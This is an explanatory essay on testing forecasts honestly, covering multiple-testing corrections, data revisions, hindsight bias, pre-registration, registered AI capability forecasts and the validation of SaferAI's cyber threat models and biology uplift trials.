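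Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate how good the best of many worthless strategies will look. They use the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of those returns, in annual terms. If a strategy's true ratio is zero, the ratio measured over one year will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. For N independent strategies of this kind, the expected value of the highest measured ratio is approximately

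(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and z(p) is the value that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below with probability p. So:

- for N = 10, 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79 ≈ 1.57
- for N = 100, 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 ≈ 2.53

An investor would be delighted with either figure, but the expected future ratio is zero in both cases. A longer test lowers the expected maximum, which is divided by the square root of the number of years, so over five years the two results become 0.70 and 1.13. Bailey and colleagues calculate that someone with five years of data should try no more than 45 independent variants, or the best can be expected to show a ratio of 1 by luck alone.

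The formula is the same whether the year of data was labelled "training" or "held-out". If a researcher looks at ten strategies' results on the held-out year and reports the best, the expected ratio is still 1.57. Bailey and colleagues therefore object that the hold-out method ignores how many models the researcher tried. They admire one pair of researchers who described a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on the following six months of data, which did not yet exist.

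Halbert White's "reality check", published in 2000, is a way of allowing for the search. It asks whether the best model's lead over a benchmark is larger than the best lead that luck would produce among all the models tried:

1. Calculate each model's average lead over the benchmark and note the largest.
2. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of dates at random from the real one, using the same dates for every model.
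3. Subtract each model's real average lead from its lead in the artificial history, so that no model has a true advantage, and note the largest lead that remains.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the artificial maximum is at least as large as the real one.

If that happens in 300 of 1,000 artificial histories, luck would produce a winner this good 30% of the time. Drawing the same dates for every model keeps twenty near-copies of one idea from counting as twenty separate attempts. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) describes later refinements, including one that identifies every model that beats the benchmark, not just the best one. It also cites a proposal that new stock-market factors should clear a t-statistic of 3.0 instead of the usual 2.0, because researchers have already tested hundreds of factors.

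Another approach tests the method used to choose a strategy. *Research uncovers new sources of financial model risk*, an article in the trade press, describes how Bailey and three co-authors divide a dataset into blocks, use half of the blocks to pick the best strategy and the other half to test it, and repeat this for many different ways of splitting the blocks. They then count how often the chosen strategy ranks in the bottom half of all the strategies on the test blocks. A high count means that picking the top performer does more harm than good, but it doesn't show that any particular strategy is bad.

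A researcher who wants to apply these corrections may not remember every variant they abandoned, and nobody has a list of what other people tried on the same data before choosing which ideas to pursue.

### The case against out-of-sample tests

Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian argued in 2004 that economists trust tests on held-out data too much. Researchers can try many models until one passes, they pointed out, whether the test uses held-out data or the data the model was fitted to. Statisticians can correct both kinds of test for this, so a result isn't more credible simply because it came from held-out data. If a relationship is real and stable, a test that uses all the data is also more likely to detect it than one that splits the data. After a split, the first forecasts rest on coefficients estimated from a short stretch of history, and only the later part of the record counts towards the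 score.

Welch and Goyal accept this for a researcher who is certain that the model is correct and stable, but nobody studying the stock market has that certainty, and an out-of-sample test is one of the better ways to notice that a relationship has changed. They also think the critics should have measured how often the test detects predictors that succeeded in sample, because nobody would propose one that failed. In simulations where the book-to-market ratio truly did predict returns, the out-of-sample test detected it only 42% of the time overall, but 67% when the in-sample result was significant.

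They also reply that most predictors did well until the oil crisis of 1973–75 and badly over the following three decades. If the models had failed for lack of data, their worst forecasts should have come early, when the coefficients were least certain. From 1976 to 2005 the book-to-market model did worse than a plain average even with coefficients estimated from the full history.

That is strong evidence against the particular models, but a test with a 67% detection rate would miss a real predictor one time in three. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, show that a variable with a genuine, stable effect can easily do badly for a long time. They also found that most of the significant predictors beat the historical average once they imposed sensible limits, such as ruling out coefficients with the wrong sign. The gains were small, though in their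 view large enough to matter to an investor. But Campbell and Thompson proposed the limits when the history was already known, so their result is also a backtest. Later researchers adopted both the out-of-sample score and the limits, and *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* finds it surprising that newly proposed predictors still fail. This is less surprising if researchers now search for variables that pass the out-of-sample test, as earlier researchers searched for variables that fitted the data.

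### Data that nobody had at the time

Even a carefully built expanding-window test can use information from the future if the data have since been revised. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of national output within weeks and revise it for years as tax records and fuller surveys arrive. Suppose the first estimate for a spring quarter shows slight growth, and the agency later revises it to a sharp fall. If someone runs a recession model today on the revised figure, it will show a warning for that spring, but a forecaster who ran the same model at the time would have seen no warning.

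Because economic data are often revised, economists store every vintage of a dataset and give the model the one available at the forecast date. Welch and Goyal also waited an extra month before using inflation figures in their monthly tests, because those figures come out a month late. Meese and Rogoff avoided seasonally adjusted data, since the usual adjustment for a given month uses data from later months.

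In 1991, Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch tested the US government's index of leading indicators, which was meant to foreshadow changes in output. The final revised index did this well, but most of that ability disappeared when they used the index as it had stood at each date. The government had revised the underlying figures, and over the years it had also changed the index's components and weights, partly to match past recessions better.

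Revised data don't always make a model look more accurate. In 2003, Jon Faust, John Rogers and Jonathan Wright tested exchange-rate models on dozens of data vintages and found that the models usually predicted better with the original figures than with revised ones, perhaps because traders had reacted to the original figures at the time. They also found that some well-known evidence for long-horizon predictability appeared only in vintages from a period of about two years around the one used in the original study. Outcomes are revised too. A growth forecast can be right on the first estimate and wrong on the final one, so the forecaster has to say in advance which estimate will count.

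### Separating a wrong model from wrong inputs

Many forecasts are conditional. They say what will happen if emissions, spending or the number of attackers follow a certain path, and the path may turn out differently. Any miss then has two parts:

forecast − outcome = (forecast − model's result with the true inputs) + (model's result with the true inputs − outcome)

The first bracket is input error and the second is model error. Meese and Rogoff gave their models the true inputs, so they measured only model error.

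In 2020, Zeke Hausfather, Henri Drake and colleagues did something similar for old projections of global warming, whose original models were often impractical to rerun. A climate projection combines a guess about future emissions with a physical claim about how strongly the planet responds to them. The two are linked by forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. Hausfather and colleagues divided each projection's warming by its assumed forcing, and compared the result with observed warming divided by the best estimate of actual forcing. They used only the years after each projection was published.

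In an invented example, a projection assumes that forcing will rise by 1.8 watts and predicts 0.9 degrees of warming, or 0.5 degrees per watt. The world warms by only 0.6 degrees. If forcing rose by 1.2 watts, the real response was also 0.5 degrees per watt, so the physics was right and the error was in the assumed emissions. If forcing rose by the full 1.8 watts, the real response was 0.33 degrees per watt, so the physics was wrong.

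Of 17 climate projections published between 1970 and 2007, 10 were consistent with the temperatures that followed, and 14 were after adjusting for differences between assumed and actual forcing. The best known is James Hansen's 1988 projection, whose middle scenario gave roughly 50% too much warming. Much of the excess came from assuming faster growth in methane and in the family of gases that includes CFCs, which governments agreed to restrict in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The projection's warming per unit of forcing was consistent with observations. The adjusted test is somewhat easier to pass, because scientists know past forcing less precisely than past temperature. It also assumes that warming is roughly proportional to forcing, so a model with thresholds or sudden jumps would need to be rerun.

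The same split applies to the invented ransomware forecast of 1,000 successful attacks, 20 for each of 50 gangs. Rerunning the model with the 40 gangs left after the arrests gave 800, which matched the police count. The rerun is no use as a forecast, but it is a fair diagnosis, and it traces the whole miss of 200 to the input. If there had been 60 gangs and the police count had still been 800, the rerun would have given 1,200, a model error of 400. The original forecast would still have missed by only 200, because its gang count was too low and offset half of that error.

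Correcting a model's inputs gives a fair test only if the analyst says beforehand which numbers are inputs, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures the inputs without using the outcome. Estimating the number of gangs by dividing recorded attacks by an assumed number per gang, for example, would guarantee a match. The choice of inputs needs particular care in threat models that multiply factors together. If the analyst may correct the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the success rate, the product will always equal the number of successful attacks. Hansen's model could still have failed after its emissions were corrected, because its prediction of how the planet responds to emissions stayed fixed. A threat model also needs at least one number that stays fixed when the inputs are corrected.

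## Hindsight experiments and pre-registration

Anyone who grades an old forecast, or tries to recall how many variants they tested before one worked, has to reconstruct what people believed before they knew the outcome. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, and most of their experiments suggest that knowing the outcome influences the reconstruction.

### Knowing how it turned out

Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), gave students in Israel a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event with four possible outcomes. One event was the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the war had ended, with a different ending for each group, so three of the four read something false. Everyone then gave the probability of each outcome in the light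 of the description. These are the average answers, in percent, from the English-speaking students:

| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 |
| Stalemate with a settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events, and the probability students assigned to the reported outcome rose in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The description of the conflict between the British and the Gurkhas mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp setbacks. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who believed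 the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

In a second experiment, 80 students read an ending and tried to answer as if they hadn't. They still rated that ending 9.2 points more likely than students who didn't know it. A third experiment asked students to guess how people who had not read any ending would answer, and knowing an ending raised those guesses by 8.7 points. Fischhoff also describes a study of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, in which people wrote down probabilities for possible events beforehand and later tried to remember them. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened.

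Later work mostly supports the effect but finds it smaller. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.17, which they call small. This is equivalent to a gap of about 0.35 standard deviations between people who know the outcome and people who don't. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found an average gap of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. If answers follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means the typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't.

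Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) repeated the second experiment closely, with 890 people, and found a gap of 0.60. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of such attempts, also lists two failed replications, from 2024 and 2025.

Even a shift of about ten points would matter to someone grading a forecast from memory. Suppose a forecaster gave an event a 34% chance and it happened, but everyone now remembers the forecast as 45%. The Brier score improves from 0.44 to 0.30. The remedy is to grade only what people wrote down at the time, but many old forecasts about AI use phrases such as "quite likely", which somebody has to turn into a number. Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that asking graders to disregard the outcome would not help much. Finding graders who don't know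 the outcome would be better, though that is difficult for well-known events. Hindsight bias can also be unfair to forecasters, because failing to predict a surprise that nobody could reasonably have foreseen starts to look like incompetence.

### HARKing and undisclosed choices

Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". *HARKing* (1998) defines it as presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come before them. In philosophers' terms, this is accommodation passed off as prediction. Kerr cites survey data suggesting that at least some forms are common and widely frowned upon, but concedes that research is needed to determine whether HARKing does more harm than good.

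The psychologist Mark Rubin distinguishes three kinds of HARKing, or hypothesizing after the results are known. Researchers can construct a new hypothesis from the results, which Rubin considers never acceptable, or retrieve one from published work, which he considers always acceptable. They can also suppress a hypothesis they held beforehand, which he accepts only if it was poorly tested and has no bearing on the conclusions. Retrieval still needs care with forecasts, because an analyst who finds a 2021 forecast that came true has found a real prediction but may have passed over fifty that failed.

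A researcher can also stick to one hypothesis and search among ways of testing it. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed how far this can go. They had 20 students listen either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track. The students who heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger by birth date, after an adjustment for their fathers' ages, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.040). The numbers were all real, but Simmons and colleagues had left several choices about the data and the analysis open until they found a combination that gave a significant result.

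To measure the effect of such choices, they then used random numbers to simulate 15,000 experiments with no real effect. Each experiment started with 20 people per group, and they counted how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level.

| Choice left open | False positives |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Which of two outcome measures to use, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group after a failed test | 7.7% |
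| Whether and how to allow for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three groups to compare | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The last figure applies to a researcher who uses all four freedoms and reports whatever succeeds. It is not an estimate of how many published findings are false, which also depends on how often researchers test true ideas. It does show that a few choices, each defensible on its own, can make a significance test almost worthless. Someone who grades an AI forecast has similar freedom over which systems to include, which version of a benchmark to use and when to measure the result.

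Simmons and colleagues mainly recommended disclosure. They asked researchers to set the rule for ending data collection before they start, list every measure and every group, and report results both with and without any exclusions or statistical controls. This takes little effort, but it relies on researchers remembering and admitting what they tried.

### Evidence on committing in advance

Pre-registration relies less on memory, because researchers publish the prediction and the scoring plan before the outcome is known. The idea goes back at least to 1966, when David Bakan suggested a central registry where researchers would record which form of a significance test they planned to use. Medicine adopted registration on a large scale around 2000, after a US law created the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov.

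Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none were registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered in advance, and only 2 (8%) found such a benefit. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so if the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome at the end of the trial, the success rate might have been similar to the rate before 2000.

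Many other things changed at about the same time. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute became more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin found that later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an effective rival instead of a placebo. They also ruled out a decline in industry sponsorship as an explanation, but they don't claim that registration caused the fall. They counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, and 18 of the 25 had received their first funding before 2000, so some investigators may have registered well after their trial began.

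In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens made a similar comparison in psychology, between ordinary articles and registered reports, which a journal agrees to publish after reviewing the study plan but before the results exist. The first hypothesis held up in 96% of 152 ordinary articles but in only 44% of 71 registered reports. Honest testing could hardly produce a rate of 96%, because even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect would succeed only 80% of the time.

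It is unclear how much of the gap comes from fixing the analysis in advance, because registered reports also prevent journals from rejecting a paper over a disappointing result. More than half of the registered reports were replications, and some may have tested findings that people already doubted, but the success rate among the rest was also only about half. Researchers may also choose this format for their riskier ideas.

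Parapsychology provides an unusual check on pre-registration because most scientists believe there is nothing to find. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, compared studies from an early registry in that field with unregistered ones published over the same period. Significant results appeared in 16% of the registered studies and 46.6% of the others. Some of this difference may arise because the researchers who chose to register were more careful in other ways. If psychic powers don't exist, 16% is still well above the 5% expected from a single test per study, so either some registered studies had several chances to find a significant result or something else went wrong in them.

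People often recommend pre-registration as a protection against hindsight bias, but the evidence so far doesn't support this. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, studied 351 researchers who had presented posters at conferences. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports that the correlation between pre-registering a study and finding its results expected afterwards was −0.01. The researchers described their own feelings and chose whether to pre-register, so the study does not settle the question. But a grader needs only the dated record, which is just as useful if its author now thinks the result was obvious.

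### Two AI predictions fixed in advance

Two teams committed to predictions about language models in advance and reported how accurate the predictions were, one in 2023 and the other in 2024. Both predictions concern systems that are now long out of date.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. OpenAI extrapolated from smaller models that had used no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, meaning the amount of calculation that goes into training. It assumed that

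average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is compute and α and k are positive constants estimated from the smaller models. Suppose a small model solves each problem on 10% of attempts and k is 0.1. A thousand times more compute multiplies the left-hand side by 1000^(−0.1), or about one half. Halving the logarithm means taking the square root of the pass rate, so the forecast is about 32%.

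OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training had finished, using only information from before training began. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The other five forecasts were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

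This was a real forecast over a large jump in scale, but outsiders have to take some of it on trust. OpenAI kept the registration private until the result was known. It charted only one of the six groups and gave no naive benchmark, though it disclosed the main miss. OpenAI acknowledged in the report that other abilities were hard to predict. One example is Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Larger models had been getting worse at this, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

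Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for another reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the probability that models place on the wrong options. Suppose a model's probability for the right answer rises from 20% to 30% as it grows, while its probability for one wrong option rises from 15% to 35%. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it is more confident in the right answer. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

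In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 public models on eight standard benchmarks. Three summary scores captured about 97% of the variation. They fitted S-shaped curves that convert the summary scores into a score on another task. In May 2024 they published the formulas for their predictions and promised to check them on new models four months later.

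The formulas are exact enough for anyone to apply. The one for unscrambling words implies that a model scoring 80% on all eight benchmarks should get about 38% on the task, and a model scoring 90% should get about 73%. By 1 September, Ruan and colleagues had collected 20 newer models, including Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is far larger than any model used in the fit. They report accurate predictions for four tasks where earlier researchers had thought ability appeared abruptly. Predictions for school mathematics problems with simple prompts were "a bit off", but still better than predictions from training compute, the main alternative.

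The formulas need the new model's benchmark scores, which nobody has until the model exists. Like Meese and Rogoff's test of exchange-rate models, this test uses the true inputs, so it measures only the error in the formulas. It therefore supports the claim that scores on different tasks are correlated, but it does not show how good models will be by a given date.

By a strict standard, the registration also falls short because it gave formulas without stating how large an error would count as failure. It included formulas for two AI agent benchmarks, but the September update does not report testing them on new models. In July the team fixed a minor issue that slightly changed some results, so the original predictions are in the May version. The September update also adds results on three harder benchmarks, for which the team fitted new curves and chose new cutoffs after the scores were available.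 Those results are a backtest and deserve less weight than the registered ones.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests how far such extrapolations can reach. It fits a curve like OpenAI's, with an added constant for errors that more compute doesn't remove, to models trained with less compute and predicts the result of the one trained with the most. On the benchmark it examines, the forecasts were useful when the smaller training runs were within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. Beyond that, the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable. OpenAI had extrapolated over a factor of at least 1,000, so its success may be partly due to its choice of problems or to luck. But the 2025 work is also a backtest, since the target model already existed.

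### What a registered forecast should contain

These cases suggest what someone registering a forecast of AI risk has to pin down. The invented ransomware analyst from earlier, who gave a 70% chance of at least 900 successful attacks in 2025, could have registered the following in January of that year:

| Item | What the analyst fixes |
|---|---|
| Model version | A dated copy of the formula and all its settings, open to anyone |
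| Inputs | 50 gangs, from the January police register; only this number may be corrected in a later diagnosis |
| Event definition | At least 900 successful attacks on firms with fewer than 250 employees, as counted in the police's first annual report |
| Scoring rule | Brier score, averaged with equal weight over every question in the registration |
| Naive benchmark | 30%, the share of the past ten years with a similar jump |
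| Unresolved items | Void if no count appears by July 2026, with all void questions listed beside the score |

The last row is easy to forget and can change a verdict. Suppose an analyst gives ten events an 80% chance each, and seven happen. The average Brier score is (7 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64)/10 = 0.22. If the analyst can later argue that two of the three misses were impossible to resolve, the average drops to 0.115. AI forecasts are particularly vulnerable to this because benchmarks become less reliable as models improve. METR regards its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and a forecast that reaches such a limit needs a rule that its author wrote before knowing which answer the rule would favour. Forecasting tournaments avoid much of this problem by setting the questions and the scoring for everyone.

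Pre-registering a vague prediction doesn't make it any easier to judge. Even if "AI will seriously disrupt critical infrastructure by 2027" were registered in advance, people could still disagree about whether it came true.

Private registrations are a harder problem because a forecaster can deposit twenty sealed predictions and open only the one that came true. A public registry helps only if someone follows up on entries with no reported results. Kaplan and Irvin looked for the main papers from 84 heart trials and found that 10 had never published one, even though the trials were large and well funded.

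Forecasts of near-certain events can score well without showing any skill. An analyst who gives a 99% chance that criminals will use AI in at least one ransomware attack next year will almost certainly get a Brier score of 0.0001. A naive benchmark forecast of 99% receives the same score, so the analyst's skill score is zero. The benchmark should be included in the pre-registration because, without it, a list of such forecasts looks like an excellent record.

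People can also search for a design that gives the result they want before they register. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* argues that when results depend on small details of design, and researchers gain from being different, they will pre-register whichever design is likely to contradict the existing literature. The studies then disagree even though each one follows its plan. Someone forecasting AI capabilities could similarly use pilot runs to find prompts and tasks that give a dramatic result, then register that set-up. A reader could detect this only by seeing the pilot runs, or by testing the same forecast with a set-up that someone else had chosen.

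## Tests of quantitative threat models against incidents and experiments

Threat models are harder to register and score than benchmark forecasts, because the harms they estimate are often rare, badly recorded or both. One of the most detailed public examples comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation. In December 2025 its researchers published a general method, along with the nine cyberattack models that include the ransomware example. Murray and colleagues divide the method into six steps:

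1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into factors.
3. Estimate a baseline for each factor, without AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, which so far means two sets of hacking tasks called Cybench and BountyBench.
5. Ask experts how AI systems of different abilities would change each factor.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

### Where past data enter

Combining every type of attacker, target and attack in Murray and colleagues' examples would give 560 scenarios. To shorten the list in the cyber report, they favour attacks that have been common in the past, and drop unrealistic ones and near-duplicates. They accept that this biases the method towards familiar threats, but think the bias may be justified for estimates covering the next twelve months, when entirely new kinds of attack are likely to be a small part of the total.

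In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. They propose that one team write detailed accounts of catastrophes that have never happened, and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. Under a federal programme, American insurers already estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack on Atlanta. The proposed method widens the range of events that a model covers, but it provides no outcomes to check the estimates against.

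The team also selected only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. With the best AI systems of October 2025, estimated risk rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, but this is weak evidence that AI helps cybercriminals in general, because the team had already left out the cases where it expected no help. Estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to simulated experts who thought AI tools would get in the attackers' way, and partly to the narrow ranges those experts gave.

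The team based the baselines on news reports, case studies and figures from government agencies, police forces and security companies, mostly from the previous two or three years. Each baseline model had one reviewer, a cybersecurity expert, and the team typically adopted any changes to the values that the reviewer suggested. Both practices are sensible, but the same records and reviewers can't then be used to test the baselines. Murray and colleagues also warn that seeing a finished model may have shifted the reviewers' own estimates closer to the model's.

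Modellers also have freedom in choosing which records to compare a model with. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply the SaferAI method to the capability limits that AI companies set for themselves. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. Anterola and colleagues reasonably treat the FBI figure as a lower bound, since most victims never report to the FBI. But the two figures differ by a factor of 30, so a modeller who chose between them after seeing a model's output could make very different models look accurate. Anterola and colleagues describe their other settings as illustrative, and they conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too weak to support any number.

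Even a fair test of the baseline would provide little evidence about the effect of AI, which enters at step 5, where there are no past data to fit. SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. They covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, and each had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the team used experts simulated by a language model. Murray and colleagues say that readers should not treat the results as a forecast.

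The models could still produce forecasts. Someone could freeze the current version of a model, wait for a more capable AI system, look up the rise in harm that the model predicts for that system's benchmark scores, and compare it with later records. Murray and colleagues suggest this kind of test, and say that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly figures show no change, something in the model is probably wrong. One of their models also implies that each ransomware gang will launch substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and they expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice.

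That prediction would need resolution criteria, starting with how large a rise counts as "substantially more". It would also be hard to attribute a rise to AI, because AI capabilities and attack numbers are both changing. Ransom payments vary a great deal from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, so a rise of a third could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation, although a tenfold increase would be hard to miss.

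### The falsified estimates

SaferAI tested its review process by altering three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, rewriting the reasons to match, and sending the result to one of its expert reviewers. The reviewer knew that the scenario might contain false values, but not how many or where.

| Stage of the attack | Original | Altered | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
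| Gaining higher access rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files for extortion | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

He objected to all three, each time favoring a value closer to the original. Murray and colleagues conclude that, at least for cyber risks, "the process works as planned".

They do not report how he responded to the nine unaltered estimates, and the result depends heavily on this. If he had picked three of the twelve estimates at random, he would have had a 1 in 220 chance of finding exactly the altered ones. If he had objected to nine at random, he would have had a 38% chance of catching all three, and if he had objected to all twelve, he would have been certain to catch them. The warning may also have made him more suspicious than an ordinary reviewer.

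If he did leave most of the genuine estimates alone, the trial shows that an alert specialist can spot large changes to individual numbers. This is useful because such changes can be hard to see in the total. Here the two increases partly offset the one large cut, so the product of the three probabilities fell only from 0.32 to 0.19, a fairly modest difference for a model with such uncertain inputs.

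The trial is no evidence that the original numbers were right, because nobody compared them or the reviewer's opinions with a measured success rate. The team had warned that all three original estimates relied on weak source material. If the reviewer had learned from the same sort of industry reports, he and the team could agree and both be wrong. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for any check based on consensus. The trial also did not test the predicted effects of AI, because the estimates were baselines.

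Murray and colleagues checked whether the nine experts' confidence in their estimates of AI's effects made sense. They assumed that an expert whose estimate is far from the group's average should give a wider range. The correlation between distance and width, calculated for each expert, ran from 0.08 to 0.8 with an average of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their ranges much better than others. One expert gave a value only a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. These checks can expose careless answers, but the group's average might also be far from the truth.

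### Substitutes for outcomes

Jackson and colleagues, who include several SaferAI researchers, acknowledge the lack of outcomes to check AI risk models against. The modelled catastrophes have not occurred, and near misses are poorly documented. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, damage estimates vary so much between sources that backtesting is difficult. The workshop's 22 experts therefore discussed partial substitutes for outcome data.

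In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one input at a time across its plausible range and sees how far the result moves. In the simplified ransomware model, 10 gangs making 200 attempts each collected $6 million a year. Varying the number of gangs from 1 to 40 moves the total from $0.6 million to $24 million, while varying the attempts per gang from 75 to 500 moves it from $2.25 million to $15 million. Better information about the number of gangs would therefore help more than better information about attempts. An error in an input would matter less if large changes in that input barely affected the result.

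Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the factors that drive the risk in a model are stable. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the total change in risk among the factors. In a model that only multiplies its factors, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate by half, total risk triples, and the attempts account for log 2 / log 3, or 63%, of the change. If other experts' estimates put the factors in the same order of importance, the model is at least internally coherent.

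Neither method can detect a missing factor or a mistake that all the experts share. A model could pass both and still be wrong by a factor of 100. Jackson and colleagues accept that such properties do not guarantee accuracy, but see them as a way to limit the damage from bad inputs and show where the uncertainty lies.

Testing single components against experiments is more promising because it brings in new facts. An uplift trial compares people who have access to an AI system with people who don't, to measure a factor that experts would otherwise guess. Jackson and colleagues propose comparing the model's estimate with the trial result before using the result to update the model.

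### An uplift trial that people had forecast

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, run from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. A random half could use only ordinary internet resources. The others could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants in both groups worked independently on tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

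The team registered its main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, in advance. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The largest difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with language models also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

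Other people had recorded predictions before the results came out. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, reports that the result surprised most of the domain experts and superforecasters. Active Site, which ran the trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that many experts had predicted a larger effect.

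This is a real test of foresight, and it matters for threat models because they rely on the same sort of judgement about the effects of AI. But so few people finished that the trial measured the effect of language models imprecisely. The ratio of the two groups' completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A forecast that a quarter of the language-model group would finish was clearly wrong, but the trial can't rule out that language models double the completion rate, because a doubling lies inside the interval.

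Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with language models, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome. Both results make a threefold effect unlikely for the systems and people in the trial.

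A computer-based study from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found a much larger effect. It recruited 10 people from non-scientific backgrounds for written questions, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience for longer tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, participants with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

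The two studies measured different things, and both results may be right. But using 4.16 rather than 1.42 as the multiplier for a novice's chance of success in the laboratory would make a threat model's total nearly three times as high. The same difficulty applies to the SaferAI models, which infer the success of real attacks from benchmark tasks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists validated links between laboratory tests and real-world risk as work still to be done.

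The trial tested forecasters' judgement, not a threat model's output. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions from their cyber models before someone runs an uplift trial on hackers. They expect such trials to be the least noisy real-world check available.

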